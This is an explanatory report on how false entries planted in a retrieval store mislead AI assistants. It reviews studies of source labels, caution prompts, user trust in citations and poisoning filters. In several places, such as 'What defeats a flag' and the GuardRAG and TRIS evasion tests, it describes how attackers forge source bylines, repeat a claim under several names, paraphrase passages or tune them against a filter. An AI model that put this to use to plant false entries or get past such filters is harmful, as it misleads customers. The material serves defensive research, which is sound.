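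When Zeng and colleagues supplied only misleading documents, accuracy dropped to between 27% and 46%, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. Their selection method partly explains this result, because they classed a document as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. GPT-4o still scored highest of the eight models on these documents, so they do not seem to mislead only OpenAI's models.

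The result with ordinary retrieval doesn't have that problem, but it is narrow. The store contained only Reddit discussions, and the models could remember many of the claims from training, so the result doesn't show that a help desk assistant is better off without its documents. The benchmark also dates from when models were much weaker, and its comparison with people is based on four participants and 64 claims.

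### Does telling a model to be careful help?

Two of these teams warned their models beforehand. Shah and Ozgur told their agents to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible, and Zeng and colleagues told theirs that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong. The models still did badly. The warnings may have helped a little, but neither team repeated the test without them.

Pradhan and Goley compared three additions to the prompt, in chats where the analyst stood alone. A general request to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically changed the index by at most 0.11, mostly upwards. Another was an instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The most detailed listed the kinds of check that would expose the planted errors, such as whether the interval fits the sample size. They included this list to find the upper limit of what a prompt can do, since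 a real operator would not know the error in advance.

Each cell in the table gives the index with impossible statistics, then the index with valid ones. A careful model would have a low first number and a high second one.

| Model | No addition | Request to verify statistics | List of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
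| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts to check statistics produce blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. The request to verify statistics lowered trust in valid statistics for all six models, and the list of checks cut Sonnet 4.5's trust in them by nearly half.

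But their figures also support a more favourable reading. The list widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5. The simpler request gave Opus 4.5 almost the same gap and lowered its trust in valid statistics by only 0.05. So a prompt can help some models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, though the accompanying loss of trust in valid statistics varies by model. With the list, Qwen and OLMo trusted the analyst more whether the statistics were valid or impossible, which is a good reason to test such a prompt before relying on it.

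Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, found a much clearer benefit from cautioning the model. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, they gave six models patient cases that each contained one invented medical term. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports 300 cases and gives a lab test called "serum neurostatin" as an example of an invented term. On average, the models repeated or elaborated on the invention 66% of the time. A one-line caution cut the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. The caution reminded the model that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

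Members of the same group later tested GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that it accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had, but in only 7.67% with a single cautionary prompt. The prompt reduced acceptance far more in GPT-5 than it had in GPT-4o.

These results are consistent with Pradhan and Goley's because the tasks differ. In theirs, the invented term was in the user's question, and no other source supported or disputed it. To do well, a model only had to say that it did not recognise the term, and its medical training gave it something to check the term against. General doubt is enough for that, but it doesn't help in a chat with four conflicting sources, where the model has to decide which one to doubt.

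Every Mount Sinai case also contained an invented detail, so a prompt that made the model suspicious of every unfamiliar term, including real ones, would have scored just as well. Pradhan and Goley could detect suspicion of true information because they tested valid statistics alongside impossible ones.

At the help desk, a reminder that the information may be wrong applies equally to the 30-day entry and the 90-day one. It might lead the assistant to mention the conflict or abstain, which would be better than a confident "90 days". But it gives the model no reason to prefer the true entry, whereas a flag on the unverified entry might. A request to verify the statistics would not help, because neither entry contains any.

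Planted entries resemble false claims in documents more than they resemble false terms in questions. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions.

The most recent evidence on warnings comes from a Mount Sinai-led study published in September 2026, which covered more models but measured how they responded to prepared clinical instructions, not how they chose between a true source and a false one. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, 19 of which improved. In the experiments that test the choice between sources, GPT-5.4 is the newest model with published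 figures for a caution prompt.

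## Experiments with source labels and warnings

A source flag, unlike a general warning, applies to one passage, so it can give the model or the user a reason to prefer the 30-day refund entry to the 90-day one. In experiments so far, most models could tell which source was better, but many gave this little weight when they answered.

### Ways to flag the refund entry

Suppose the legal team uploaded and reviewed the 30-day entry, while the 90-day entry came in through a contractor's account and nobody reviewed it. The simplest way to use this difference is to have software save the uploader, the date, the original file and the reviewer's name when a document enters the store. *Data Provenance*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, lists hashes and digital signatures among the ways to check a document later. A signature shows who approved the file. A hash is a short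 code computed from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. If an attacker overwrote the 30-day entry instead of adding a second one, its hash would no longer match the one on record.

If entries have a recorded review status, the help desk could also limit searches to reviewed ones. This would keep the 90-day entry from reaching the model, but it would also exclude any true entry still waiting for review.

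Another option is to mark doubtful claims in the text itself. Clarity Gate, an open-source tool proposed in January 2026, checks a document before it enters the knowledge base and looks for claims that lack a needed qualification. It changes "Revenue will be $50M" to "Revenue is projected to be $50M", and it sends claims that need outside evidence to a person. The mark stays in the sentence when software splits the document, so it reaches the model regardless of the prompt. The tool checks how a claim is worded and whether it fits the rest of the document, but it can't establish whether the claim is true. The 90-day entry is short, definite and self-consistent, so it would probably get a mark only if the tool sent it to a person who could not confirm the rule.

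The developer's own test was small, with one invented scientific document, 39 ambiguities and eight questions for each of six models. The marks raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75% to 100% and GPT-5 Mini's from 81% to 100%, while the other four models did well without them. The developer retested one ambiguity and found that asking those two models to abstain when uncertain also worked. The test used gaps and contradictions, which are easier to mark than a plausible planted claim.

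A reliability score lets the flag affect the ranking of passages. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each type of source a weight and multiply it by the passage's similarity to the question:

Score = similarity × source weight

If both refund entries have a similarity of 0.90, and the help desk weights the legal team at 1 and contractors at 0.5, the legal team's entry scores 0.90 and the contractor's scores 0.45. On a collection of 120 health documents, this method raised precision in the top five results (the share that belonged there) from 0.48 to 0.72. The documents' metadata already identified the weak sources, so the test shows only how much good labels help when they are available.

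Getting the labels is a separate problem. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes tests under two conditions. In the first, every Wikipedia document has a credibility score of 10 and every planted document has a score of 1, which gives an upper limit on performance. In the second, a model assigns the scores. A help desk that has never reviewed its entries faces the second condition, which is harder.

The software can also tell the model where a passage came from, for example with a line above it that reads "Uploaded by a contractor, not reviewed", or show the customer that line beside the citation. Unlike a filter, these flags leave the false entry in place, so they work only if the model or the customer acts on them.

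### Source names

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the name of a source can determine which of two conflicting values a model chooses. They gave models two tables that described the same fictional person, building or event but differed in one value, such as a date of birth. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 of these pairs. Each model chose between the two values, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users.

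Their measure is a change in probability, unlike Pradhan and Goley's Source Preference Index, which used numerical estimates:

Source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

A is the value in one of the tables. If a model gives A a 50% chance without sources, and 70% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs the other value, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

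Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". This preference helps if a planted entry has no known origin, but it also means that even a weak source can make a false entry more convincing. In the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, government agencies led no source by 29.6 points but led social media users by only 3.4 points.

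The models rarely abstained because of the conflict. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, even with the sources shown.

A model that broadly prefers institutions may still be unable to tell a good newspaper from a bad one. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it the answer a named news site gave, and asked again. The site's figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The benchmark uses 132 real news sites with published reliability ratings, and the researchers ran 13 models through nearly 670,000 trials.

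A careful model should change its answer more when the site is more reliable. For every model, the correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was 0.02 to 0.06 (0 means no relation). These correlations combine questions with answers of very different sizes, which could hide an effect. But the researchers also compared sites on the same question with the same error, and the more reliable site produced the bigger change only 51 to 52% of the time. The models responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, though that effect was small too. Newer and larger models were better at judging whether a claim was true, but no better at judging sources.

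This may be because the model misjudges the site, or because it judges the site correctly but doesn't use that judgement. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had some idea which sites were reliable. The changes in their answers correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings, so both problems contribute. The 0.46 may overstate how much the models relied on their ratings, since they could see the claim when they rated the site and may have marked the site down if the claim looked wrong.

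Asking for a rating helped a little, raising the correlation between the size of the change and the site's published reliability from about 0.03 to 0.09. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller benefit in a side trial of rating documents for trustworthiness. The accuracy of the model gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, which could easily be chance. TruthfulQA was not designed to test planted documents, so the trial provides little evidence about whether ratings help against them.

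Models may respond more to broad kinds of source than to the reliability of particular ones, which would reconcile the results for invented sources and real news sites. The help desk's labels, such as "legal team" and "contractor", would name different kinds of source, which models can probably distinguish more easily. However, Schuster and colleagues had their models pick an option without reasoning or writing an answer, so the same preferences may not appear when an assistant writes to a customer.

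### Accuracy records

A model has no way to know how reliable a company's contractor is, but the help desk could tell it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this kind of label on 13 models, including some released in 2026. In each scenario, two sources disagree about which of two things is true. One source was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. If exactly one of them is right this time, the odds in favour of the source with the better record are:

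(7/8 × 4/8) : (1/8 × 4/8) = 7 : 1

The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. A model that always follows the better record changes its choice every time, for an effect of 100 percentage points. A model that ignores the records has an effect of 0. In separate prompts, the researchers asked which source had the better record. These are the results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

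| Model | Names the better source correctly | Effect of swapping the records, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All eight models could almost always name the better source, but only some used that information in their answers. GPT-6 Sol used the records perfectly, while Qwen3.8 27B did not use them. The other five models were smaller and often couldn't name the better source at all. A company therefore can't assume a label works because the model can repeat it correctly. It would have to swap the labels and check whether the answers change.

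The prompt can greatly change the effect of the swap. Zhang and colleagues tested several additions to the prompt with three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios. Restating the relevant facts, including the records, just before the question raised the effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5 27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points for Qwen3.6 27B. Organising the same facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence brought the effect to 64.4 and 65.0 points respectively. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. This suggests that the help desk should put the label next to the question and tell the model how to use it, for example by following the reviewed entry when two entries conflict.

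A label works even better when it settles which answer is correct. When a trusted record contained the true answer, the eight models in the table chose that answer at least 96.8% of the time. An official policy entry marked as current would be closer to this case than an entry with a good track record would.

Models can move towards an answer even when its source has a very low rating. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a test in which two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a predictor's choice and its stated accuracy. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice when its stated accuracy was 25%, the level of chance, and even when it was 0%, where they should have moved away. So a very low score on the 90-day entry might still leave the model more likely to answer "90 days" than if the entry had been removed.

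The form of a record may matter too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models evidence about a coin, either as a list of 64 tosses or as the total numbers of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would give both forms the same weight as 64 new tosses. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses, and the totals the weight of 9 to 151. When the totals were first written out in a reasoning step, both forms had the weight of 58 to 67. This is a reason to try more than one way of writing a contributor's record, although the coin test doesn't show how models treat such records.

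### What defeats a flag

An attacker can write a false source label into the document, such as the forged legal department byline in MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* example. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, models treated invented agencies as credible simply because the prompt named them, and a planted line such as "Source: Legal Department" could have the same effect. The help desk's software should therefore write the label from the upload record and keep it outside the passage. Even then, the model receives both the real and forged labels in the same prompt and may confuse them.

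Good provenance records don't help much if a trusted source has been compromised. If the attacker uploads the false 90-day entry from a legal team member's account, the record correctly names that account and the hash matches the new file. The label then strengthens the attack, because the legal team's high weight moves the entry up the ranking. A digital signature might stop this if the attacker has the password but not the signing key. Requiring a second person to approve every change might also stop it.

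An honest, reliable source can also be wrong about a particular claim. If a source is right seven times out of eight, a model that always follows it will repeat a false claim one time in eight. Reliability also depends on the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about films, but that nobody has ratings by subject for large numbers of sources.

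Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, studied how far models extend trust from one topic to others. Six models read about two villagers who forecast river levels, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models believed a new river forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more when it came from the better forecaster. Five of the six also gave that person 18.2 to 30.3 points more credit for other natural explanations, such as the claim that goat pens had caused a fever. They gave almost no extra credit for explanations that involved spirits. That limit is generous, since skill at forecasting a river is little reason to trust someone about fevers. At the help desk, a contributor with an excellent record on delivery times might get too much credit on refunds.

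Repetition can override a source flag. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and two copies of a table with a different value, each from a different social media user. All 13 models now preferred the social media value, with an average shift of 33.9 points. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's value. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to how many users it came from. An attacker could exploit this by planting the 90-day rule in two or three entries under different names.

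Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but it usually did not restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when government tables conflicted with unsourced ones, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government tables.

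Models can also do better when the prompt explains where each report came from. Zhang and colleagues compared two people passing on the same observation with two people reporting separate ones. The separate observations changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and Qwen3.5 27B's by 58.7. Repeating a single report changed the Qwen model's choices by only 2.0 points. A provenance record could supply this information by noting which entries are copies. Removing duplicates would be simpler, but an attacker can evade that by rewording each copy.

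### What users do with citations and warnings

User experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think the help desk could leave the model alone and rely on customers to check the source. The largest test of citations, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Links to references made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. However, the rise in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

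Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, likewise found that citations raised trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Checking may have exposed the bad ones, but participants chose whether to check, so those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

Few people seem to open the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. These rates are very rough because the sample was so small, but the students were told to judge accuracy, so ordinary customers may well click less.

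People describe themselves as more careful than that. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. Of these, 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time but not always, 3.9% said they never checked, and 1.4% said they always did.

The same researchers then tested labels in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, correct or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots showed source icons, a confidence rating, or a sentence, such as a warning that few sources agreed.

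The labels had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers 3.77 with a high-confidence label and 3.62 with a low-confidence label. The low-confidence labels lowered the ratings of correct and wrong answers by similar amounts, so they made people slightly more doubtful without helping them find the errors. After the researchers revealed which answers were correct, the type of label no longer affected trust. Participants couldn't open any sources, so the experiment measured first impressions, not whether a warning leads people to check.

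Li and Aral measured clicks and found that a warning can discourage checking. When they highlighted the text that the AI was unsure about, people trusted the answers less, but they also clicked less and spent less time on them. Reference links led people to click more and spend more time on the answers.

The evidence on users is thin. None of these four experiments tested a warning that a source was unreviewed, and the citations they used were valid, broken, random or impossible to open. A planted entry is different because a customer who opened it would find the same 90-day rule the assistant gave.

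## Benchmark tests of filters that screen passages before the answer

Since few users check sources, the help desk might want software to remove planted passages before the model reads them. Such a filter usually has only the question, the retrieved passages and sometimes a model's answers, so it can't look up the truth and relies instead on features common in planted text. In benchmark tests, several filters cut attack success from above 60% to below 10%. Most of those tests used PoisonedRAG passages, in which these features are unusually clear, while a refund entry with one changed number has very few of them.

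### What gives a planted passage away

| Signal | Why a planted passage might show it | Filters that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording | The attacker tuned the text for a retriever, or joined two unrelated parts | RAGuard chunk filter |
| Unusual closeness to the question | The attacker copied the question to rank highly | RAGuard chunk filter, TRIS |
| Close resemblance between passages | The attacker wrote several passages for one question | TrustRAG, RAGDefender, GuardRAG |
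| Contradiction between passages | The false claim conflicts with true ones | Trust Index, ReliabilityRAG |
| Distance from the rest of the batch | The planted text differs from ordinary text on the topic | Trust Index, TRIS |
| Strong influence on the answer | An attack works only if it changes the answer | RAGuard-ZKIP |
| Conflict with the model's own knowledge | The model learned the true answer in training | TRIS, TrustRAG |

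Five similar planted passages form a tight group, so a filter that discards outliers may keep them. A filter that discards tight groups will keep a single planted passage that is unlike the rest.

The name RAGuard is confusing here. Besides the benchmark of Reddit posts, it belongs to two separate filters, the RAGuard chunk filter and RAGuard-ZKIP.

### An early comparison of defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Seven attacks try to make the assistant give a particular false answer, and the other six try to make it refuse to answer. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and read five passages per question.

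Three of the defences remove passages. One measures perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds a text, and another measures the length of the passage's embedding vector. TrustRAG first removes groups of similar passages, then has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity | Vector length | TrustRAG |
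|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 63% | 64% | 6% |
| CorruptRAG, two versions | 88–89% | 89–90% | 89–90% | 3–4% |
| Inserted instructions, two versions | 94–97% | 94–98% | 94–97% | 3–5% |

The two simple filters made almost no difference. The perplexity filter probably fails because most planted text is fluent prose written by language models. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that a perplexity threshold missed all of PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions.

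TrustRAG stopped most attacks but also seems to prevent some correct answers. One attack, Phantom, failed completely in this benchmark because the retriever never returned its passages, so its results show how the defences affect answers when no planted passages are retrieved. In that test, accuracy was 99% with no defence and 82% with TrustRAG.

The other four defences reword the question or change how the model uses the passages. Of these, RobustRAG was the most effective against false answers, but 23 to 31% of attacks still succeeded.

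Zhang, Xin and colleagues also reduced the attacks' success without a filter, simply by adding more passages with the correct answer to the store. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of added passages and to 3% with a large number. The success rate of the strongest version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. A help desk could state its refund period in several entries, although staff would have to update all of them whenever the rule changed.

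### Wording and closeness to the question

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* that the part of a PoisonedRAG passage that gets it retrieved should read differently from the part that contains the false claim, even if the whole passage looks normal. Their RAGuard chunk filter therefore splits each passage in half and scores the halves separately. A half's score is the average of −log *p* over its words, where *p* is the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, assigns to each word given the words before it.

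The filter flags a passage if any of these is true:

- The difference between the two halves' scores is in the top or bottom 2.5% of a reference sample.
- The higher of the two scores is in the top 2.5%.
- The passage's similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%.

These tests are designed to flag at most 10% of clean passages (5% + 2.5% + 2.5%). The system also retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, so that enough clean ones remain after filtering.

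Cheng and colleagues tested their filter against white-box PoisonedRAG and compared it with whole-passage perplexity and TrustRAG. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate:

| Filter | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 69.7% / 40.7% | 39.6% / 41.6% | 70.4% / 58.7% |
| TrustRAG | 55.2% / 5.9% | 67.3% / 7.9% | 68.6% / 1.6% |
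| RAGuard chunk filter | 2.8% / 3.8% | 3.9% / 7.6% | 9.9% / 5.9% |

TrustRAG missed few planted passages but removed more than half of the clean ones. The chunk filter did well on both measures, but there are reasons for caution. Cheng and colleagues describe the reference sample as 1,000 random passages from the store. With that sample, the similarity test should flag nearly everything, because the top 15 passages out of millions are bound to be closer to the question than most random ones. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter with thresholds based on clean passages retrieved for other questions, a more sensible choice, and measured a false-positive rate of 9.8%.

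Each PoisonedRAG passage contains a copy of the question, and when Kumar and Sahaym deleted that copy, the filter missed most of the passages. This is the bigger concern because an ordinary false entry has no such copy.

### Groups of similar passages

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) explains that an attacker who writes several passages for one question tends to reuse phrases or a template, so the passages' embeddings lie close together. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked this in 900 cases across three attacks and three question collections. In 896 of them, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the clean ones.

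TrustRAG looks for such groups with k-means, a standard method that sorts items into a fixed number of clusters. A single planted passage forms no group, so this step should do little against it. The developers' own tests in *TrustRAG* (2025) are consistent with that. Clustering worked well when more than 20% of the passages were planted, but at 20%, or one passage in five, the system depended heavily on a later step, in which the model resolves conflicts between the passages and its own knowledge.

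RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, introduced, first estimates how many passages are planted and then decides which ones. For questions with a single-passage answer, it works like this:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into two clusters.
2. It picks the five most distinctive words in the batch and counts the passages that contain at least three of them.
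3. If more than half of the passages do, it takes the size of the larger cluster as the number of planted passages. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one.
4. It finds the pairs of passages that are most alike, and removes the passages that appear in them most often, up to the estimated number.

When planted passages outnumbered clean ones four to one, the filter tested by Kim and colleagues cut attack success against Gemini 1.5 Pro on Natural Questions from 89% to 2%. It runs on an ordinary processor and needs no extra calls to a language model. Attack success stayed between 5% and 15% when they simulated attackers who made their passages less alike, swapped in synonyms or rephrased sentences. The filter did much worse in BlendedRAG, a more complex assistant, where it cut average attack success only from 90% to 62%.

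The filter sorts passages into two clusters, each containing at least one passage, so its estimate of planted passages is never zero and it removes at least one passage even from a clean batch. The tests also guaranteed that at least one clean passage reached the filter.

GuardRAG is more cautious. It retrieves ten passages in place of five, drops near-identical copies and groups the rest. It then scores every group of three or more:

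Suspicion = closeness to the question × log(group size + 1) × 1 / spread

GuardRAG gives the highest score to a large group of passages that is close to the question and has a small spread, meaning the average distance of the passages from the group's centre. It removes the group with the highest score, or removes nothing if no group has three members. Against black-box PoisonedRAG with five planted passages, attack success averaged 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO over six models, including GPT-5. Without a defence, attack success against one of those models, Llama 2 13B, was 77 to 87%.

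Jiao and colleagues tested two ways to evade their filter, GuardRAG, on HotpotQA. Splitting the five planted passages into two differently worded groups barely helped the attacker, and GuardRAG still cut attack success from 76% to 6%. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the filter to choose five that were less alike. GuardRAG removed only 72% of these planted passages, and attack success was 23%, compared with 77% without the filter.

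Genuine passages can also resemble each other, and these filters can flag them as an attack, even though agreement between independent sources is normally a reason to believe a claim. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean store, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the clean passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. A help desk faces this risk if its refund rule appears in a policy page, an FAQ and an email template.

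### Three checks in a row

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three signals on the theory that an attacker would struggle to avoid them all:

- **Clustering:** A second embedding model, different from the retriever's, sorts the passages into three clusters, and TRIS keeps only the largest.
- **Overlap with the question:** TRIS discards a passage if its first 20 tokens share most of their words or phrases with the question.
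- **Consistency:** A language model answers the question from memory, and TRIS discards passages that strongly contradict this answer without evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

By default, TRIS uses the consistency check only if the other two checks disagree. The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 questions per collection, 50 retrieved passages and five planted ones written in the black-box PoisonedRAG style.

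| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without TRIS | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct under attack without TRIS | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct under attack with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Correct with no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the overlap check, so TRIS was mostly detecting the copied question. On Natural Questions, the overlap check alone cut attack success to 4%, compared with 33% for clustering alone and 68% for the consistency check alone.

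Munir and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the overlap check and paraphrases the question. On average, 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50 on Natural Questions. With clustering and the overlap check, attack success was 32%. Running the consistency check on every question lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about 0.35 seconds for the default setup. That delay is probably too long for a customer waiting in a chat window. When the researchers placed paraphrased passages at the top of the context, attack success with all three checks was still 33 to 40%, though that test had only 30 questions.

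Munir and colleagues didn't test TRIS against attackers who also know which second embedding model it uses. Their comparison with TrustRAG was inconclusive. In 30-question tests, paraphrased attacks succeeded 27 to 33% of the time with TRIS and 20 to 30% with TrustRAG, and the researchers withdrew their claim that TRIS had an advantage.

Clustering also needs a large number of retrieved passages. With only five, attack success with TRIS was 85 to 93%, because five passages are too few to divide usefully into three clusters. A help desk using OpenAI's default limit of ten passages would have little margin above that.

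The consistency check can't help with facts the model never learned, such as the company's refund period. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check removed no passages, true or false. The other two checks still removed all 30 planted passages, but those were again PoisonedRAG passages.

### Which passage changes the answer?

A planted passage has to affect the answer to do any harm. RAGuard-ZKIP, the filter that Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, proposed, measures this effect directly. The model answers once with all five passages and then five more times, with a different passage missing each time. Every passage gets this score:

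*A* = (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*H*)

Here *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*H* is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the passage is removed. The filter discards the passage with the highest score, and the model answers again from the rest.

Attack success was zero in every completed test with the filter on, but it was already low, at 2.9 to 10.1%, with ordinary embedding-based retrieval. The attack could affect only 33 to 190 questions per condition, and Kumar and colleagues used their own rewritten passages, not PoisonedRAG's. They have not yet tested the filter against several planted passages. They expect the filter to miss these, because if two passages make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

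The score also has trouble telling harmful influence from useful influence. If the store is clean and only one passage gives the refund period, removing that passage changes the model's answer from "30 days" to saying it doesn't know. If the similarity *s* between those answers is 0.2, the passage scores at least 0.8. If the model instead has both refund entries and answers "90 days", removing the planted entry changes the answer to "30 days". The two sentences are almost identical, so *s* might be 0.95 and the first part of the score only 0.05. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss small changes, such as a date that is off by one year, and can remove an unusual true passage.

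### Several signals in one score

The filter that Giri and colleagues built at Tampere University in Finland combines more signals than any of these. For each document, it looks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions between the document's two halves, contradictions with other documents, and distance from the centre of the batch. From these it estimates a poison probability, *P*. The overall score is the Trust Index:

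*T* = 0.4*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*)

*F* is factuality, which here means how strongly the retrieved documents support the answer, and *C* is how consistent the documents are with each other. All three range from 0 to 1, and the tool flags an answer if *T* is below 0.5.

This formula has a weakness, because *P* can lower *T* by no more than 0.25. If *F* and *C* are both about 0.75 and *P* is 0.9, then *T* is 0.30 + 0.26 + 0.025, or about 0.59, and the answer passes even though the tool is 90% sure of poisoning. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply *T* by a further factor when *P* exceeds 0.70:

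Factor = 1 − 0.4 × (*P* − 0.70) / 0.30

For *P* = 0.9 the factor is 1 − 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.733, and 0.59 × 0.733 = 0.43, so the tool now flags the answer. In the intended case, the model ignored the planted text and answered from the genuine part, so the flag warns of a contaminated source, not necessarily a wrong answer.

Each test run on TruthfulQA had 100 samples, about 15 of them poisoned. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

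| Type of false document | Share caught | Out of 15 | Accuracy over all 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted instruction | 100% | 15 | 99% |
| Added contradiction | 53.3% | 8 | 92% |
| Subtle misleading qualifier | 20% | 3 | 88% |
| Swapped name or number | 0% | 0 | 85% |
| Mixture of all four | 40% | 6 | 91% |

The tool's main result is 91% accuracy on the mixture of 85 clean and 15 poisoned samples, compared with 85% for accepting every sample. It caught six of the poisoned samples and missed nine. On swapped names and numbers, it was exactly as accurate as accepting every sample.

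With 15 poisoned samples per run, the percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0 to 20.4% for swaps and 30.1 to 75.2% for contradictions. The test also counted a sample as missed if the retriever never returned the altered document, so these figures may somewhat understate how well the tool judges the documents it receives.

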